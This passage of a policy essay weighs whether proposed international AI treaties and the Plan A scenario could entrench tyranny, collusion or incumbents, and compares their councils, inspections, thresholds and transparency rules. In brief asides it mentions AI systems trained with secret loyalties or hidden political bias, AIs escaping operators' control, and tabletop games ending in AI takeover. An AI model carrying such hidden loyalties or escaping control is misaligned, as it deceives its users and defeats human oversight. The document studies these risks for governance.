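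A narrow agency can also expand its powers. In Caplan's environmental scenario, governments find separate treaties too weak, so they sign a single broad one and put economic pressure on countries that stay out. The agency that enforces it needs so much control over the economy that it ends up running much of domestic policy. An agency that licensed the AI used by most businesses might grow in the same way. But Caplan says this would make world government more likely, not inevitable, and countries would have many chances to stop along the way.

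There is also little historical evidence for this argument. Caplan admits that there are few cases and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as a single case. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which control less of people's lives and often deliver reasonable prosperity, have long survived alongside free countries. Their officials can travel abroad without losing much faith in the system. Rival states therefore seem to matter most as a check on the worst regimes.

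Caplan feared technologies such as brain scans, which could screen future leaders for secret doubts, much more than better surveillance of the public. Replacing a ruler's human allies with loyal AI would also solve the problem of secret doubts. A treaty that stopped AI from becoming capable of this would remove one tool that could make a tyranny permanent, although its inspectors would gain other such tools.

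### How likely is tyranny?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and 25% if it fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a one in five chance of countries merging into one. On his figures, an AI treaty would add much to the danger only if it made countries more likely to merge.

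Nora Belrose gave a much higher estimate in the 2023 debate. Belrose argued against a pause because countries would probably never agree to a global one, and because enforcing it if they did would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. In a comment on 21 September, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at "ballpark 30-40%" if efforts to stop AI worldwide succeeded. This is not the chance that campaigning for a treaty, or even signing one, would end in tyranny. If the efforts had a 5% chance of success, the overall risk by this route would be between 1.5% and 2%.

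Manheim objected that "working" could mean a new world body with military powers that stopped chip production, or an ordinary treaty under which several countries inspected one another. Belrose replied that the estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty, but that a pause would very likely need global governance, which would be the main route to tyranny.

The 30–40% is one person's judgement, not a measurement, and Belrose did not break it down. Some invented numbers show how much it depends on the need for global governance. Suppose that a successful pause has a 90% chance of needing it, that global governance leads to tyranny 39% of the time, and that an ordinary treaty does so 2% of the time. The chance of tyranny is then:

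- 0.9 × 39% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 35%

Someone who agrees about both dangers, but sees only a 30% chance that a pause needs global governance, gets a much lower answer:

- 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × 2% ≈ 13%

Two people can therefore agree completely about how dangerous a world government would be and still disagree about a treaty.

An ordinary treaty might be enough, because rivals that already want to inspect each other don't need a higher authority to order inspections. Manheim points out that countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty without creating anything like Orwell's world state. Alexander calls it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here", since the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign or don't comply, as with the Kyoto climate treaty. But Alexander allows that frightened governments might all move towards a police state if an AI did something as drastic as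 launching nuclear weapons.

Gerald Monroe, another commenter on Belrose's post, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable or militarily useful technology that countries had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These bans needed no world government, but industry could replace CFCs with something more expensive, and neither technology seemed likely to decide a war. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued.

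Belrose's two grounds leave few acceptable treaties, because a treaty has to be strong enough to work while leaving its members independent. Mutual inspection could achieve this between governments that have agreed to it, but it doesn't address countries that refuse to join. Barnett thought that a lasting pause might require war against such countries. Coercing a state that never consented resembles global rule much more than a US–China inspection visit does.

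The acceptable risk of tyranny also depends on how dangerous AI is. Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at 1–2%. On that estimate, accepting even a 13% chance of tyranny would be a terrible trade. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Someone who agrees with him might accept a 13% risk if the pause removed most of the danger and even permanent tyranny was better than extinction. But Alexander also thought that a world that never developed AI had at least an even chance of disaster or severe decline within a century, partly through rising totalitarianism, so a very long pause might not save liberal government even if its enforcers behaved perfectly.

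### When both governments gain from dropping the protections

Two governments could entrench their power without creating a world government, just by agreeing to change the treaty's terms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post by the blogger 1a3orn, criticises Plan A for its missing decision procedures and weak privacy guarantees. The replies to the post include the argument that the two governments would change the terms in this way. One commenter claims that for every plan that shares power, there is a nearly identical one that gives more power to the people carrying it out.

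Governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out the same agreement without zero data retention, a rule under which AI companies do not store what users type. They would gain more from that version, because they would keep the inspectors and the limits on AI and could also read people's conversations. The commenter compares Plan A with the hope that several rival superintelligences would look for human allies. In the commenter's view, the superintelligences would be more likely to bargain with one another and leave humans with nothing.

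Suppose the payoffs look like this:

| | Government A | Government B | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protections | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Without them | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The total is 11 in both rows, so the switch only moves two points from the public to the governments. Better inspections would not prevent it, because neither government is cheating the other.

A government will drop the protections unless it faces a large enough risk of punishment. Suppose there is a chance r that a court, an election or a scandal punishes it for dropping them, leaving it with a payoff of 2 instead of 5. Its expected payoff from dropping them is 5(1 − r) + 2r = 5 − 3r. This is less than the 4 it gets from keeping them only if r is greater than one third, so a government that saw a one in five chance of punishment would still drop them.

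If both governments must agree to the switch, only one of them needs to face a risk that high. But a government may be able to drop the protections at home without anyone else's agreement. An American court could then protect Americans but not people in China. The table lists a single public, but there are two, and the Chinese public cannot vote its government out.

Even in a democracy, a court can act only if somebody brings it a case. A user has to discover that a company kept their conversation and find evidence of who read it. The judge then has to rule against security officials who may say that the treaty, and perhaps human survival, depends on secrecy. If the government has already weakened the courts by the time it signs the treaty, they will be less able to stop it from abusing its new powers.

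To prevent the switch, voters would have to care a great deal about a technical rule. The commenter on 1a3orn's post thinks they could do this in theory, by screening politicians and policies very strictly, but is deeply pessimistic because Americans usually vote for whichever candidate they dislike least. Voters would also have to prevent the switch in every term. If the chance of it were 5% in each four-year term, the chance of it happening within ten terms would be about 40%. A later election might reverse it, unless the government had used what it learned from people's conversations to make losing unlikely.

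Other states might help preserve the protections if removing them required everyone's consent. If each government had an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 51% with two governments and 83% with five. But if three of the five followed Washington's lead, the chances would not be independent, and having more members would add much less protection.

Another reply to 1a3orn suggests that European governments would want to use AI for their state secrets without letting one another spy on that use. They might audit one another, and companies could then offer the same privacy to ordinary customers. 1a3orn doubts that foreign citizens would get access to such secure AI, and expects small companies to compete on privacy more eagerly than the EU, the US or China would. Still, governments auditing one another would have their own reason to look for spying,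 unlike inspectors searching for illegal training.

Plan A relies most on public visibility to guard against authoritarian or oligarchic rule. One of its writers replied to 1a3orn that the plan would spread advanced AI among more companies and countries and let the public see more of how developers train and regulate it. The writer conceded that the US and China could start with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether this wasn't equally true of the alternatives. The writer also argued that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator.

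That is a reasonable defence of Plan A against its rivals, but it does not show that the protections would survive. Making research public also would not necessarily reveal surveillance, since people could know how a company had trained its model without knowing who was reading their conversations with it. To make the switch visible, inspectors would have to check how companies and governments handled users' data and publish what they found.

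The collusion argument also applies well beyond AI treaties. A president and a parliament could agree to cancel elections and share the benefits, but in most established democracies they don't. One reason is that they would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If AI did all of that work, as Forethought fears, the argument would be very strong. While governments still depend on people who can refuse, dropping the protections is risky, so an early treaty has a better chance of keeping them than one signed after AI has taken over those jobs.

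### Protection for those already ahead

A treaty can favour incumbents even if its members keep every promise. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, thinks AI centralises power by default because it lets people turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently, and because AI subordinates may be more loyal than human ones. In Alexander's summary, Pope believes good rules would help small laboratories catch up, while bad ones would concentrate AI in a few big companies on the grounds that those companies were safer.

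The cost of complying with a treaty's rules can be enough to entrench large companies. If meeting the requirements cost each developer a hypothetical $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half. The large company might even welcome the requirements. States with the most chips could gain a similar advantage if a treaty froze the number each state could own, just as nuclear arms control gave a special status to the countries that already had the bomb.

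McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, fear almost the opposite, that a treaty would constrain the United States, which leads in AI, while other countries caught up or overtook it. In their view, many governments want international rules partly to hold back American companies. Plan A's writer, in the exchange with 1a3orn, agreed that whoever is behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If that is right, the leader is unlikely to write a treaty designed to keep it ahead.

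Whether a treaty helps the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100, a rival's scores 80 and a newcomer's scores 20. A ceiling of 100 would let both the rival and the newcomer catch up if they could get enough chips. A freeze on chips would make catching up much harder for both. A treaty with both limits could let the rival close the gap through better algorithms, while the newcomer would have too few chips to get near the leader. If the leader is the US and the rival is China, American dominance would shrink and the two countries' joint lead over everyone else would grow. McBride and Thierer could be right about the first effect and Pope about the second.

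McBride and Thierer also worry about who would shape the rules. They argue that safety agreements never bind illiberal governments, which break their commitments when security is at stake, but give those governments a chance to weaken international norms together. They cite cooperation between Russia and China on more authoritarian norms for the internet. They add that limits on AI could become limits on speech, and that other countries might press the US to give up some of its constitutional protections.

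A treaty would be most dangerous if democracies followed its rules and authoritarian states did not. Good inspections would make that less likely, but they would not stop an authoritarian state from arguing for rules that suited it. Other members might accept those rules if they wanted its signature enough. Any censorship or surveillance it asked for would then apply to every member, and inspections could confirm only that members were complying.

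A treaty could easily remove some of the advantage to companies. It could license any developer that passed the same tests, and governments could pay for the tests. But a licence is useless without chips, so this would help a start-up in California much more than a country with no data centres.

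## Treaty drafts that halt the most capable AI

A treaty that halts AI development needs someone to decide which AI is too capable, look for violations and eventually end the halt. In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US and China do nearly all of this. Other drafts rely on a larger council, government safety institutes or national regulators. The choice affects who could abuse the treaty and who could stop them.

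### A council of two

Under the agreement, an Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and orders inspections of suspected sites. At first its only members are the US and China, and it acts only when they agree. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how people use them and classifies research. The council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and either country can veto the body's decisions.

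Every other country that signs accepts the same limits but has no vote on the council. The council may invite some of them to its debates, and all of them can attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council, but want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the US and China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not sign. Scher and colleagues would still encourage it to declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors.

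The vetoes make it hard for either superpower to turn the technical body against the other, but they also make the halt hard to end. The agreement has no expiry date, and its drafters leave open the conditions for lifting the halt, though they suggest, among other things, that alignment research should first have years of proven success. If one of the two governments came to favor the halt for reasons other than safety, it could keep the restrictions in place until the other withdrew.

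### What the agreement limits

The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and caps further training of models that existed before it at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them free to download. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must give the technical body the code and supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing on site, in any country, and either can refuse or demand changes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s reaches 10²² FLOP in about 17 minutes. A French company training a modest language model in such a data centre would need permission from two foreign governments, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work.

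Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents have 120 days to put them in registered sites, though they keep ownership and can use the chips remotely. Governments update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body also monitors chip factories, and the council can cap how many AI chips they make each year. Registered sites could have resident inspectors and cameras, and the council might be able to shut off their chips remotely when it can't verify compliance.

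Military and intelligence data centres could get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. Neither country would be likely to sign without a provision like this, but outsiders would then see the least of the sites where a government might run its most intrusive surveillance.

The technical body can change any of these numbers, subject to the council's vetoes, and in an emergency the Director-General can immediately change the main ones for 30 days. Scher and colleagues already think the chip limit may have to fall from 16 H100s to eight. The exemption for small computers, which matters most to ordinary people, therefore depends on officials who will be under pressure to narrow it as algorithms improve.

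### Inspections that a superpower can refuse

Monitoring at registered sites is continuous, so the council's consent matters most when someone suspects a hidden site. If American spies found signs of a secret data centre in China, the United States could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. But the council has to approve the inspection unanimously, so China could block it.

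Brazil would have no such veto. If the US and China agreed to inspect a site there, Brazil would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Brazil could reject individual inspectors. Challenge inspections would be limited to 20 per country each year, but the council could raise that limit.

Refusing would hurt China, because the US would assume the worst. But the agreement then gives the US few options between sanctions and force. Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions", from hacking to military strikes, on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The council, which MIRI calls a possible neutral arbitrator, reviews these actions only afterwards. In a dispute between the US and China, the council would consist of those two countries. If a ruling against the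 attacker needs consensus, as the council's other decisions do, each country could block a ruling against itself.

Article XII also covers more than its wording suggests, because the agreement defines any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Dozens of models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2025, so secretly training a fairly ordinary chatbot could give another country legal cover for an attack. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in emergencies. The attacker would also have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat was gone, and not use the attack to seize territory or change the regime. These conditions are sensible, but the attacking government is the first to judge whether it has met them.

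### Researchers and whistleblowers

The agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that could evade monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal. A division of the technical body, in which every member country has a representative, decides which restricted work to ban and which to monitor. If the division bans a topic, nobody may teach it, fund it or publish on it.

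Each country sets its own penalties. Scher and colleagues think these may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating some deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. This would help protect a Canadian scientist from Chinese officials, but would do less to protect a Chinese scientist from the Chinese government.

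Researchers can ask the division to reconsider a restriction, but the agreement gives them no right to appeal to anyone else. Americans might still challenge a restriction in court on free-speech grounds. The law is unsettled because the Supreme Court has never ruled on the nuclear secrecy rules that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent.

The agreement's best protection for individuals is for whistleblowers. Governments may not punish them or their families, company secrecy agreements do not bind them, and member countries must offer them asylum. Asylum is especially valuable because whistleblowers who can leave their country do not have to rely on their own government's goodwill.

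But these protections apply to people who report breaches of the agreement or a serious risk of extinction. No clause stops a government from using the chip register to find the servers of a newspaper it dislikes, so an official who exposed this might not be protected. If the government punished the official, any complaint would go to the council.

### Changing the agreement, leaving it or refusing to join

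The council can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. It must send all members the proposed change with an explanation, but it can ignore any changes they suggest. The United States and China could therefore delete the whistleblower protections together, even if every other member objected. A procedure like this would make it easy for governments to carry out Plan A without its privacy rules, as the commenter feared.

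A country can leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members can still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. The council could probably make a country with two or three data centres comply, but the US seems much less likely to ship its data centres abroad because a treaty it was leaving required it to. For the two largest members, the exit rule depends on good faith or the threat of war. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not require, kill switches that would let each of them disable the other's chips.

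Countries that do not join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once the US and China have, and would consider sanctions against those that hesitate.

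### The version with fifteen votes

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence, has a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft is probably older, because the November 2025 agreement still contains a stray reference to the International Superintelligence Agency, the inspectorate that the draft proposes. The two have the same training and chip limits but distribute power very differently.

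| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The US and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amending the treaty | Any member state can block it | The council decides alone |
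| Other member states | One vote each in a yearly conference on policy and budget | Suggestions and a review every three years |
| Details of declared training runs | The agency keeps them private unless it finds a violation | The US and China receive them |

With all 15 members voting, eight could send inspectors into the US or China over that country's objections. The five permanent members would need votes from three elected members to form a majority. A majority could still misuse its power and could change many technical definitions without a formal amendment, but two governments could not control the system alone.

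Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it reflects who holds power in AI. They may be right that neither superpower would sign a treaty under which other countries could outvote it. But since the limits on AI are identical, the smaller council does not make the halt stricter. It may make the treaty easier to sign, but it gives other countries almost no say.

Some of the other changes favour researchers. If Anyone Builds It would restrict all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning and allow officials to monitor some researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. The November agreement narrows the research restrictions and drops the tracking of whereabouts. But it also adds the remote off-switch and removes a rule that let a training run go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days.

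### Is the agreement less dangerous than the present course?

Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse because they see a far greater risk in a superintelligence controlled by ten people or fewer. The agreement addresses that greater risk because, if it works, nobody builds a superintelligence, and American and Chinese inspectors are well placed to notice if the other country tries.

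The comparison assumes an obedient superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn how to build one in time. They think the present course is more likely to kill everyone, including the ten. Their case for a halt rests mainly on the risk of extinction, and the argument about oligarchy should be more persuasive to people who expect developers to keep control of their AI.

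They also suggest that control by several countries, narrow powers and transparency could prevent abuse of the agreement. For now, only two countries would share control. The limits on the agreement's powers are more substantial. Inspectors may not take data away from the sites where they review training runs, owners keep their chips, and training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, although officials can change the agreement's thresholds.

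Transparency is the weakest of the three. The results of challenge inspections go to the council, and the Director-General may publish detailed information about tests on new models if this could reduce the risk of extinction. The only required publication is a statement of reasons when one country takes Protective Actions against another. No clause requires a court to review how a government enforces the rules at home, and none prevents its police from using information from the monitoring.

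Scher and colleagues could be right that their agreement is safer than no agreement, but it could still be much more dangerous than necessary. An appeals court, a duty to publish inspection results and a ban on using the register for domestic policing would leave the training limits intact. These safeguards would slow some decisions and might expose a few secrets. The US and Chinese governments might also reject them, which would be some evidence of how they meant to use the agreement.

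### A pause triggered by safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would set a compute threshold and test models above it during training. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the project. Otherwise, development could continue. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the US and China to join.

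This gives the central authorities much less power to abuse. There is no general ban on research and no right to bomb data centres. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and risk management, so the institutes would not have to do all the checking.

However, the institutes are public bodies, and security concerns may limit their most sensitive tests to models from their own country. Each institute would then have to accept the others' results, with American officials judging American models and Chinese officials judging Chinese ones. In early 2025, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

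A government could press its institute to approve a favoured company's model, or to find something alarming in the model of a company it disliked. Testing would not necessarily expose this, because evaluations can miss dangers and cannot yet certify that a model is safe. Outside experts would struggle to prove that the institute's decision was political.

Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what happens if the institutes disagree, how a country can leave, or what others may do if it ignores a pause. They suggest an international body could carry out inspections, but they leave enforcement to each state. Their treaty would centralize less power than the MIRI agreement and would depend much more on governments' willingness to stop their own companies.

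### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban AI above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require countries to regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. All members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, but the draft gives no voting rule. This arrangement is formally more equal than a council of two, but it leaves most of the hard decisions for later.

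Under the draft, countries would report their own large stocks of chips and negotiate an inspection system afterwards. Five of its articles rely on countries to share information, cooperate or negotiate in good faith. Countries would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the US, China and three other countries can each veto action.

The members would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and research highly powerful AI. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would make that judgement itself, although its membership and voting rule have not been agreed. Miotti says the agency should benefit all humanity, but proposes no mechanism to make it do so.

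The ban covers possession and use as well as development. Under a literal reading, people who have downloaded a capable open-weight model would now be breaking the law, which would give a government an excuse to search their computers. The wording may have looked harmless in 2023, when few models were near the limit. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by letting people keep using existing models.

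### A Narrow Path in a one-party state

*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an initial 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. During that time, countries would ban AI that improves other AI or can escape its operators' control, and developers would need licences for models above a certain size. Later phases would create lasting international institutions and eventually allow transformative AI that people could control.

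National regulators would do much of the enforcement in the first phase. They could stop training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI wants these regulators to be independent of politicians, which is the plan's main protection against a government using these powers on its critics.

That protection may not exist in China. A red-team exercise, a search for ways the plan could fail, compared the first phase with China's record in fields such as energy, finance and consumer technology. It identified four assumptions, described past cases in which similar ones had failed, and added a short scenario for each.

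One assumption was that regulators would stay independent. Chinese agencies can face pressure from the central government, local officials and companies, so a regulator might overlook one under-reported training run at first and later help hide a dangerous project. Local governments might also protect the companies that bring them investment and prestige. When the central government tried to cut air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until central inspection teams bypassed those officials.

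The plan also assumes that companies' internal controls will catch violations. Internal oversight at the retailer Pinduoduo did not stop it from releasing apps that exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data. An AI developer might split a project into parts small enough to avoid the licence rules and then combine them later. China might also lose interest in the treaty once it could make enough advanced chips at home and no longer needed access to foreign ones.

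The exercise is useful for finding weak points, but not for estimating how often they would fail. It came out of a short policy sprint, covered only the first phase and relied on a handful of cases, several chosen because something had gone wrong. Companies in other countries also evade rules, and nobody ran the same test on the US. China's civil nuclear industry is an encouraging counterexample, because international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that answer to party-led ministries.

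The exercise recommends following that model, which would mean giving up on independence and relying on competent regulators and outside verification. It also suggests stronger central supervision, possibly through the Communist Party committees that already exist in many technology companies. Such supervision might well catch more illegal training runs, but it would also give the party closer control over the companies that run China's AI, and foreign inspectors would have no reason to report that as a violation.

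## A US–China agreement built on public research: Plan A

Plan A would make public much of what inspectors learn, whereas the halt treaties would leave most of it with governments or a treaty agency. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the US and China slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

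Under Plan A, private companies would keep developing AI, and each country would regulate its own companies. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, reduces the plan to four principles: governments should slow AI progress, make companies publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and be able to undo the growth in computing power if the deal fails. Kokotajlo expects the first two to bring about the third.

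### Finding the chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the chip controls in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would put inspectors in the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country could visit. The group thinks this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

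That may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten count about 20 million frontier chips, so 1.5% would be 300,000, but they estimate that about a million have no traceable owner. Two determined governments could probably find some of those. The group calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that nobody else can keep up. A project with three times as many chips would presumably get there sooner, leaving less time for the rest of the plan.

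Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. After that, monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. The two countries could start without the hardware by sending people to check that chips were switched off, but those chips could not serve customers. Replacing these inspections with proper monitoring would take a crash programme of six to 18 months.

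Under Plan A, nobody would need a licence for a laptop. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) gives the group's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. At current growth rates, production of consumer devices would approach about twice its current level in the mid-2030s. Governments might then cap production and make manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. Plan A therefore postpones the problem of policing ever smaller computers, then deals with it by regulating manufacturers instead of searching homes.

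### A ceiling that rises

The US and China would agree on a ceiling for how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the scenario, they stop new training for about six months in 2029 while they install the monitoring. Progress then resumes cautiously until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts and the two countries pause again. Researchers use these AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If they fail, the pause can continue.

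The ceiling is also the plan's main protection against the runaway lead that Forethought describes. Kokotajlo argues that if AI progressed at a steadier pace, nobody could take over the world with a six-month lead.

Alexander gives several reasons for not keeping the ceiling in place for fifty years. The deal would probably collapse before then, a secret project might catch up, and cheaper chips would eventually make violations impossible to find. A shorter deal would also give its inspectors less time to become a permanent part of government. But the fourth principle reverses only the growth in compute, and none of the four would take back the powers that governments had gained in the meantime.

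### Four ways to share the research

The group sets three conditions for any arrangement: each government must be able to see how the other uses its chips, foreign spies must be unable to steal the trained models, and the public must still be able to use frontier AI. Four arrangements could meet these conditions, although the last is a shutdown like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, so it isn't really a version of Plan A.

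| Arrangement | Who sees the research | New models allowed? | Estimated share of new algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone, almost immediately | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with edited reports for outsiders | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate | Yes | 14% |
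| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | None to leak |

Filtered transparency leaks because researchers go home, where they can tell a government about a good idea they have memorised. Algorithmic security prevents this by confining the researchers, but then everyone else has to trust a small, isolated group that controls the most capable AI in the world. That would be dangerous even if no secrets got out.

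The group calls its percentages very rough guesses and would like security experts to replace them. If they are about right, filtered publication already reveals nearly half of the new algorithms, and full publication reveals only 20 percentage points more. Even with full publication, some knowledge would not spread easily because it consists of huge datasets. The 67% also measures the benefit of publication, since an algorithm that reaches a secret military project also reaches a start-up in Brazil. A company with the best data would still keep part of its lead over both.

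The group recommends total research transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Today, officials who want to know whether a new training method is dangerous can ask few informed people outside the company that developed it. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check the company's account, and judges could use the evidence when a company sued its regulator.

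### What could leave a data centre

Total research transparency depends on separating inference data centres, which run finished models for customers, from research data centres, which train new ones. Each research data centre would be a campus on which several companies owned buildings.

Every campus would have two internal databases. The first would hold the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of the datasets and settings, and no person could look inside it. The second would hold everything else, including the code and the AIs' written reasoning, and people on the campus could read it. Outsiders could request anything in the second database, and whatever left the campus would also go into a free public archive.

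Members of the public would have at least as much access as company researchers. Besides reading the research, they could pay an AI to search the internal records and write a report, or buy time on the campus's chips to run experiments on a half-trained model.

Plan A would limit the connection out of the campus to about one megabyte a second to stop anyone from stealing the weights. Alexander says a theft would therefore take decades, but that depends on the size of the model and how much of the connection the thief could use. A thief with the whole connection could copy a one-terabyte model in about 12 days. With 1% of the connection, it would take just over three years. The limit alone protects only very large models, though a thief would also have to hide the weights in traffic that anybody could inspect.

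Outsiders would bid at auction for space on the connection. Everyone would get a free copy of each answer, so a rich company could not buy exclusive knowledge. But it could outbid a newspaper and so decide which questions got answered first. Setting aside part of the connection for courts, journalists and universities would be an easy way to prevent this.

The rules for using AI would depend on how dangerous the use is. AIs that do AI research would run only on the campuses. Those that help build robots or study dangerous viruses could run in inference data centres, which would record everything the AIs did. Most chat and office use could have zero data retention, but only with models behind the frontier. Guards would carry the high-risk records, and some other records, to the campuses for safety researchers to study.

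### Why publicity might spread power

A company with secret algorithms can stay ahead of rivals that have just as many chips. If it had to publish them, the rivals could catch up, and the company would gain much less from racing to find new ones. For example, many researchers want AIs to keep reasoning in readable text because people can check it for signs of trouble. But a company might look for a more powerful method that nobody can read because it fears a competitor will find one first. Under Plan A, everyone would see the competitor's attempt, and whoever succeeded would have to share the result.

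Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that compulsory publication would discourage companies from inventing new algorithms. The group's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), quotes this objection and accepts it. Slowing this research is one of the plan's aims, because an algorithm can't be withdrawn once people know it.

Publication should also make it harder to train an AI with a secret loyalty. Kokotajlo compares publication to the list of ingredients on food. If a chatbot seemed to favour its maker's preferred candidate, outsiders could look at how the company had trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate. Auditors might miss such a bias or keep quiet about it. In one of the group's examples, American companies train their models to share a political bias, and American auditors don't object because their government has the same bias. Chinese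 auditors may be too busy to notice, or may not care.

However, the published records would have a serious gap. In the comments below the reply to Krier, a member of the team acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in the closed database, where only AIs could examine it. Someone could use that data to train a hidden loyalty into an AI, and the public would have to trust another AI's report that the data contained nothing suspicious. Reports from several AIs, trained independently in different countries, would be more convincing.

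Publicity is also less useful where people cannot act on what they learn. In the scenario, the public in both the US and China watches what regulators do, and Krier asks whether its writers know how the Chinese state works. Chinese censors could block the archive, and the police could arrest people who quoted from it. Foreigners would still see how Chinese companies trained their models, which might expose a plan to dominate other countries but would do little for dissidents in China.

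Kokotajlo told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that he didn't think publicity would be enough to stop an American president who wanted to become a dictator. The plan also includes a dividend from the AI economy for every citizen, honest AI advisers for voters and restrictions on AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Governments could replace some surveillance with software that examines a person's data, answers a single question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then deletes itself.

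Rodriguez worried that a would-be dictator could get around such limits. Kokotajlo answered that governments already collect the data and that the software would restrict what they did with it. Voters in the scenario use lie detectors to test politicians, but a ruler could also use them to find and remove disloyal officials. The group would rather have many companies make the detectors than risk a ban that left only one secret state project with them.

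The group has tested its ideas in about 100 tabletop exercises. Around ten began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In one, the players limited compute without publishing research. They made little progress on safety, a new US administration removed the limits, and AI took over. In another game that Kokotajlo recalled, developers kept control of their AIs, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping, despite resistance from Europe and many Americans. Such games can show how a plan might fail, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it would, especially when the people running them also wrote the plan.

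### Ten companies in a few countries

According to Alexander, the group expects that if Plan A goes ahead, about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company in 2035.

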